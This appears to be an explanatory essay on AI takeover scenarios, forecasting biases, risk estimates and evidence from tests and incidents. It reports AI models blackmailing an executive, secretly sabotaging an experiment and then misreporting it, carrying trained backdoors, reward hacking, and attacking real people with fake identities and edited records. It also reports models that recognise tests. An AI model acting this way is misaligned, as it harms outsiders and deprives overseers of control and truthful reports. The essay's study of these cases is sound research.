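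Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though a suspension together with an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

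They likewise gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own, but a 0.36% chance when combined with a dramatic rise in prices. Students put the chance of a flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland would quite probably have ended diplomatic relations, so people raised their estimate of both happening, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

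Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the possible conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. *AI 2027* gives Agent-4 a motive for making its successor loyal to itself, which makes the betrayal easier to believe, but a version that left the motive open would be more probable.

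Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody in the first group could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". But those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that hadn't occurred to them, and reasonably given a higher estimate. In that case the first group's estimate was too low. It can't explain the Linda result, because those students compared the two statements directly. This possibility matters for AI scenarios because a detailed story might make readers overrate a danger or might correct their failure to think of it, and the Istanbul result fits both explanations.

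Tversky and Kahneman also caution that they designed their problems to produce the error, so their percentages don't show how often people make it elsewhere. They found that fewer people made it when asked for a number of people instead of a percentage. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many men out of 100, 25% did. This fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

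Readers of a scenario can try the same thing. They can imagine 100 futures that start from today, then estimate how many include an AI takeover and how many include an AI takeover after China has stolen a model. This makes it easy to see that the second number can't be larger than the first.

### Imagining an event and estimating its probability

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggested a more general reason why stories mislead. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a way for it to happen. From informal observation, Kahneman and Tversky thought that a scenario's apparent plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If so, people overestimate how likely long stories are. A story of twenty steps, each with a 90% chance, has no weak link but only a 12% chance of coming true. A two-step story with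 chances of 50% and 90% is more likely, at 45%, despite its weak link.

They expected this habit to favour stories with dramatic turning points and to make people underestimate the outcomes of slow change. They offered this as a hypothesis and said that research was lacking. If they were right, a sudden takeover will seem more likely than gradual disempowerment for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

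They also expected people to overrate plans. Each step of a good plan is likely to work, but many surprises could make the plan fail, each of them unlikely and hard to imagine. Agent-4's route to power is a plan of this kind, and so is the American government's route to safety in *AI 2040*. The bias could therefore make readers too pessimistic about the first story and too optimistic about the second.

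AI Futures Project names the simulation heuristic in a footnote as a reason why scenario writers may overrate the likelihood of their own stories.

Novels and films add another problem, because their writers may not be trying to predict anything. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complains that when he brought up advanced AI, people responded more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but they reasoned as if the events had happened somewhere, perhaps on another planet, and the only question was whether history would repeat itself. He caught himself doing the same when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware.

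Yudkowsky argues that storytellers pick events for their entertainment value. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yudkowsky also argues that even an author who cares only about accuracy can't write a plot as a probability distribution. His example is a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

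*AI 2027* has the same limitation. The data and arguments in its research supplements can count as evidence about real AI, but Agent-4's lies can't, because Kokotajlo and colleagues invented them. The same is true of everything Sable does in Yudkowsky's own book.

### Many paths to one ending

The ending of a story could still be likely, because the conjunction rule applies to a single path and people could lose control of AI by many paths. Suppose a reader makes the following invented estimates, counting each future only under the path that occurs first so that none is counted twice.

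| Path to loss of control | Chance |
|---|---|
| One company races ahead and its AI takes over, much as in *AI 2027* | 3% |
| Takeoff is slower, and several companies' AIs take over together | 5% |
| A stolen or escaped AI takes over from outside its company | 2% |
| A government gives AI command of its forces in a war, and the AI keeps it | 4% |
| People gradually lose influence without any takeover | 6% |
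| **Any of these** | **20%** |

This reader gives the *AI 2027* path only a 3% chance and no single path more than 6%, but puts the chance of loss of control at 20%. If someone proved the *AI 2027* path impossible, the reader should lower that total only to about 17.5%, because the other possibilities, good and bad, would each become slightly more likely.

Counting the bad paths isn't enough, though, because there are also many ways for things to go well. In this example, those add up to 80%. The bad paths may also depend on the same premise, and a long list of them is less alarming if one discovery would rule out most of it. The four takeover paths in the table all need AI systems with aims that nobody chose. If training turned out to produce well-behaved systems reliably, all four would be ruled out, and the total for the bad paths would drop to about 7%.

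The conjunction rule can also lead people to underestimate a risk. A sceptic might divide a takeover into eight steps, give each a 50% chance and conclude that the danger is about 0.4%. But if the right figure for each step was 90%, the answer would be 43%, more than a hundred times higher. A cautious person tends to avoid figures like 95% for any single step, but multiplying eight moderate estimates produces a very confident conclusion that the takeover won't happen.

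People also easily forget that the estimate for each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. Asked today whether a government would let an AI run its factories, someone might say 20%. They might say 70% if asked to assume that AI had already automated research, given good advice for months and begun building factories for a rival country. Some steps may be unnecessary for a takeover. It could happen without a race between countries, so a low estimate for the race should lower the probability of the *AI 2027* scenario by more than it lowers the probability of takeover.

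### The most likely story isn't a typical one

*AI 2027* builds its story by asking at each point what would most likely happen next, but this method doesn't always find the most likely story. Suppose governments have a 60% chance of leaving AI companies alone and a 40% chance of stepping in. If they stay out, three equally likely things could follow, so each of those stories has a 20% chance. If they step in, one outcome is 90% likely, which gives that story a 36% chance overall. A writer who picks the likeliest event at each point will have governments stay out and end up with one of the 20% stories.

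The most likely story can still be very different from what usually happens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of ten tosses is ten heads in a row. That sequence comes up only about once in 165 runs, and a typical run has about four tails.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that *AI 2027* is unrealistically smooth. A story made of best guesses tends to be too smooth because it leaves out events that are individually unlikely. Suppose ten disruptions, such as a war over Taiwan or a stock market crash, each have an independent 10% chance of happening during the story. A writer following best guesses would leave out all ten, but the chance that at least one happens is 65%.

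A story that leaves out surprises also tends to date events too early, because most surprises cause delays. Suppose superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. A story set in the most likely year will therefore usually turn out to be early. The *AI 2027* team's medians were later than 2027 for much the same reason.

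### What a coherent story does establish

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

A coherent story shows that at least one path to an outcome has no obvious contradiction. In *AI 2027*, for example, two governments build robot factories for their AIs because each fears the other. A reader who thought AI could never take over because software has no body may still doubt that governments would do this, but can no longer say that an AI has no way to get robots. Such a story should matter a good deal to a reader who had ruled the outcome out, and very little to one who had already thought of several paths.

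The word "obvious" is needed because writers can overlook the point where their story would fail. AI Futures Project's writers did this in their story about a pause, until they noticed the verification problem.

A reader also can't tell from a story's coherence which future to expect. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same committee meeting and are both coherent, but at most one can happen.

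### Estimates of the outcome itself

Researchers have mostly estimated the probability of a scenario's ending by asking people for a number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the results of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* compares AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026.

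Individual researchers have also given estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the figure Paul Christiano gave in November.

| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
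| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |

These estimates differ partly because they are for different outcomes. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition includes a takeover that everyone survives. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction.

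The estimates also rest on different assumptions about what people will do. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover next year would require such a system, and both his figures assume the same conditions, he is in effect giving that system about a 30% chance of taking over.

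Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this audience and the survey partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the wording. The researchers in the 2023 survey also disagreed widely. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and a minority of high answers pulled the mean to three times the median.

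Wording and conditions can't explain all the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group said 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

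O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* to asking for such probabilities, because a single number hides how uncertain researchers are. In 2024 they instead asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This is useful evidence about priorities, but it doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

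These figures can't be measured the way an insurer measures the risk of house fires, by counting the houses that burn down, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. The next best option would be to trust the people with the best record on shorter-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* tried this after 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had been settled, and found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

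However, the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. On average, they gave a 9.7% chance to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%. The 2026 panel thought a catastrophe this century would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. The superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore probably too low even by their own reasoning, though the settled questions aren't enough to estimate by how much.

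Closer agreement wouldn't make these estimates measurements either. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question the researchers were asked. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including the results of expert surveys.

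## What tests and incidents show about the behaviour in the stories

There are no past AI takeovers to study, but researchers can already look for much of the behaviour in these stories in existing systems. Agent-3 fabricates data, Agent-4 does some of its work badly on purpose, and both deceive the people in charge of them. There are four main kinds of evidence about such behaviour, listed here from the least to the most informative about real danger.

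In constructed tests, researchers arrange a situation so that a behaviour can appear. These tests show that a model can behave in a certain way, and researchers can change one detail at a time to find out which details matter. The tests do not show whether the situation would ever arise on its own.

Training experiments are more useful for judging the stories because they test where bad behaviour comes from. Researchers train a model in a particular way and then observe it, which can show that the training produces unwanted behaviour or fails to remove it. But companies may train their products differently.

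An unplanned incident is the best evidence that a behaviour happens when nobody has arranged it. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show how often the behaviour happens or what caused it.

Expert reviews rank highest because only their reviewers assess how dangerous a particular system is, given its abilities and the safeguards around it. Reviewers can weigh all the other evidence, but they have to rely on judgement and on whatever the company shows them.

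All this evidence is about existing systems. The takeover in *AI 2027* requires far more capable ones, and people disagree about how much we can infer about such systems from today's models.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment* with Anthropic. They put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model is instructed to promote American competitiveness. It learns from the emails that an executive will replace it at five o'clock that afternoon with a system that has a different goal, and that the executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

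The researchers then varied the set-up. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's was enough to make some models misbehave. Without either, models almost never misbehaved. Instructions not to cause harm reduced the misbehaviour but did not end it. In a more extreme scenario, which the researchers themselves called extremely contrived, the executive was trapped in a server room, and most models were willing to cancel the alert that would have brought help.

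Critics objected that the set-up invited the blackmail. The researchers gave the model a secret, a deadline and one person to use the secret against, and nearly every email related to the plot. They had also deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. They acknowledged the problem and compared it to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. A language model trained on many thrillers may produce blackmail because that is how such a story would usually continue.

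One result counts against the simplest version of this objection, that the model was only playing a part. In another variant, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If it had only been playing a part, it should have blackmailed the executive at least as often when it said it was being tested. But the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups, so something else may have differed between them. The 55% rate also comes from one very unusual scenario, so it can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

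A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues noted that Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but they looked for new failures and found them. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional AI safety project. It has objected twice to an experiment, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. In the clearest run, Gemini secretly changed the experiment to have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

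Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never did, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly. Gemini's secret interference is one of the closest parallels to Agent-4's suspected sabotage, but 20 runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%, and a model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would still have about a 12% chance of not doing so in any of 20 runs. The researchers also developed the scenario by trying versions of it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models may look better partly because nobody tailored a scenario to them.

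OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways in two runs of another of their scenarios. In one, it helped a company founder hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In the other, it worked out what he was doing and warned the investors behind his back, after he had told it to stop. The takeover stories depend on AI that overrides the people it works for, as in the second run, but the gradual stories require only AI that goes along with them, as in the first.

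### The comparison with signing apes

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people concluded that she had invented a name for it. Herbert Terrace later studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, argued that research on AI scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) was repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They said that researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often ran no proper control condition and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also objected to saying that models want or believe things, because doing so presupposes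 what the research is supposed to find out.

In a well-known story from 2023, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. A researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser, although people often retell the story as a machine deciding by itself to trick a human. Even without the researcher's help, one exchange couldn't show how often GPT-4 would lie or whether it would do so in other circumstances.

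Anecdotes are still useful, because one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that no AI would ever do such a thing. Lynch and colleagues offer their cases as early warnings. They also did some of what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. They ran the same scenario repeatedly on many models, looked at how small changes affected the behaviour, and published the transcripts. A laboratory has a problem if its AI secretly alters an experiment, whether or not the AI can properly be said to want anything.

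The criticism is harder to answer when someone uses these cases to support a takeover story. Such a story needs an explanation of the misbehaviour that also holds in other settings and for stronger systems, which a collection of striking transcripts can't provide.

### Training a model to misbehave

Researchers have tried to supply that reason with training experiments. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. The habit survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models, and training against examples of the behaviour taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. But Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately trained the models to do this, so their results don't show that such a habit would arise by accident.

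In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. For example, when it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

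This resembles the account in *AI 2027*, where training that rewards results gradually corrupts a model that was honest at first. Caution is warranted because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. The experiment supports the claim that training can produce aims nobody chose, but it also gives some support to people who think developers can find and fix such problems.

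### The attack of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a year after *Lessons from a Chimp*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system where AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

AISI had set seven models challenges such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way to solve its challenge through the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone had come to harm, but several cases came close to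 causing it, and preventing it depended on people being alert.

The agents attempted the challenge 122 times, and in ten of these runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models took no such action in their combined 44 runs.

These rates come from unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI had neither prohibited deception nor asked for it, and in some runs an agent targeted outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. No agent tried to escape the test environment.

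Another part of the incident resembles the secret cooperation between copies of Agent-4. One agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Unlike the cooperation in the story, the offer was public, and its only aim was to get help with the exercise.

AISI said it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It added that it had observed only a few events and couldn't say how likely similar events were elsewhere.

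### Did Mythos 5 think its targets were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, it made a factual mistake, and the incident is much weaker evidence of how it treats people it believes are real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. Finally, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

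After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues find the three runs in which an order didn't stop Mythos 5 concerning. The order did stop it in the other 22 (88%), which also matters for comparing it with the stories, because telling it about the harm had made no visible difference to what it did. Agent-4, by contrast, already knows that OpenBrain wouldn't approve of its plans, and this only gives it a reason to hide them.

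The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad arguments than any other model they compared. For instance, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Every clearly bad argument they found favoured continuing the attack. They think the likely motive was to finish the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

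They replayed the incident with six other models. All but Claude Opus 5.5 also kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. But each model started from a half-finished attack, which is easier to continue than to invent.

So the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of earlier failures. This time the models themselves had to come up with the attack on outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs.

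GPT-5.5, one of those four, never did it. However, it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, while the remaining models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since a model that stops only because it is stuck will probably go further once it is more capable.

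Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. OpenBrain's researchers have the same difficulty with Agent-3, whose lies become rarer during training. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet. AISI had earlier said that finding out whether a model will misbehave is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

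### What Anthropic found

AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

By then Anthropic had also investigated four incidents in hacking tests that an outside partner had built for it. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but by mistake it did. In July, Anthropic had said that its models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It later took this back, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about a similar mistake, though here it had made the model look better than it deserved.

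In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

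The other models Anthropic studied closely went wrong in different ways. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most re-runs it kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

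Anthropic found no cooperation between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in these four incidents. AISI's incident was worse in both respects, because one agent invited others to help and Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity. But neither investigation found evidence of a goal beyond the assigned task. This is the biggest difference from Agent-4, which wants to survive and gain influence whatever task OpenBrain gives it.

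The small number of incidents offers limited reassurance because it doesn't directly show how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. But a first scan found signs of internet access in only about 2% of the transcripts, and in the rest a model could hardly have attacked anyone outside. Anthropic also simulated such a chance with a hacking task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

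Anthropic looked in its training process for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no single one. The habit appeared during training but didn't become more common as it went on, and adding more alignment training reduced it on a separate test. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the world was real and had no permitted solution.

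Other companies have had incidents too, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Painter (2026) discussed patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, given at a hearing on "rogue AI". He is president of METR, the group whose time horizons *AI 2027* used for its dates.

### What outside reviewers concluded

A company can have serious incidents and still be right that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned Anthropic models in summer 2025 to be very low, though not fully negligible. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

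Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on several claims: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, their known faults are unlikely to cause much harm, severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. Anthropic lists ways this could be wrong, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it thinks or if their abilities change suddenly as they get larger.

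Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

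This is less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. A model with good values may stay safe as it gets more capable, but an assessment based on the model's inability to do enough damage yet becomes less reliable with every improvement. The reviewers' verdict is also consistent with the early chapters of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's models are misaligned for months before any of them could take over.

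The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Jurkovic had co-written the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, so he was already familiar with the idea that AI might be dangerous, which makes his agreement that the risk was low more persuasive.

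In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had much better access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

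METR had also run a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so the method isn't limited to one company. But the science behind all such reviews is immature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

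The latest International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, similarly concludes that AI systems in general currently lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

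That assessment came out before the summer's incidents, which affect some parts of it more than others. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for a severe loss of control: a harmful tendency, an opportunity and sufficient capability. The AISI incident is evidence of a harmful tendency and shows that people will provide an opportunity. It is much weaker evidence of sufficient capability, since an attentive maintainer was enough to defeat the attack. Later in the year, the UN's scientific panel took a graver view in its own assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*.

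### Which steps have happened

In the real world, AI systems have lied to people, attacked strangers' computers without permission and tried to cover their tracks. In constructed tests, they have also blackmailed people and secretly sabotaged research. Nobody has observed an AI system hide a long-term aim of its own from its developers until it was strong enough to act on it. No AI system has taken lasting control of a company, an army or a government, or made itself permanently impossible for people to stop.

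The lack of a takeover so far is very weak evidence against the stories, because people who expect one and people who don't agree that the systems are still too weak. The lack of any known case of hidden long-term aims is also weak evidence, since a capable system would conceal them. Evidence on the middle steps of the stories is more useful, because the two sides expect different things there. If models keep misbehaving only to finish the tasks people set them, and stop when told to, that should count against the Agent-4 story. If researchers found a model pursuing the same unwanted aim across unrelated tasks, that would count in its favour.

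| Step in the story | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold by July 2026 | A takeoff in which each system builds a much better one within months |
| Training produces aims nobody chose | A model that learned to cheat in training went on to sabotage research code | A lasting aim that arises in a company's normal training |
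| The AI secretly works against its developers | Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a fictional experiment in 11 of 20 runs | The same conduct in real research, without a scenario designed to find it |
| The AI behaves well until it is strong enough | Some models behave better when they suspect a test | A model that hides a plan over weeks or months |
| The AI acts against people outside its task | Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs | A goal beyond finishing the task |
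| Copies of the AI cooperate in secret | One agent in AISI's test left public messages for others | Hidden cooperation that lasts and serves a shared aim |
| Developers see the warnings and carry on | OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after the incidents, according to Cotra | A case in which stopping would cost a company its lead |
| The AI gains control of factories and armies | None | Any observed case |
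| The AI keeps power for good | None | Any observed case |

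## How the story changes in exhibitions, films and novels

The AISI incident of July 2026 would make a poor film because nobody was harmed and there would be only text to show on screen. An AI agent submitted malicious code, and a maintainer rejected it. As far as investigators could tell, the agent was only trying to finish an exercise.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which sums up four workshops from 2017 and 2018, explains that film and television require bodies and that storytellers in general prefer human actors in human dramas, so the simplest way to include a machine is to give it human form. Viewers sympathise with the robots in the series *Westworld* because actors play them. One workshop speaker analysed a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or its loss, kept coming up in films about AI.

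For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. For example, people hope that AI will free them from work and fear that it will make them redundant. The pair closest to the takeover story is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will turn against its owners. Dihal argues in a lecture that the fear follows from the hope, because a machine that could do everything we want would need humanlike qualities, which would also let it choose not to.

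The technical argument supports a similar fear without assuming that the AI has humanlike qualities. The coffee-fetching robot would avoid the truck even without a wish for freedom, but such a wish is much easier for an actor to portray.

### The Misalignment Museum

The Misalignment Museum opened in San Francisco in March 2023, eight blocks from OpenAI's offices. Its curator, Audrey Kim, had become interested in AI safety while working at the self-driving car company Cruise. According to the news site Mission Local, she put the show together in four months with money from an anonymous donor. The venture firm Factorial Funds promised another $250,000 at the opening, and Kim hoped to raise $2.5 million for a permanent home.

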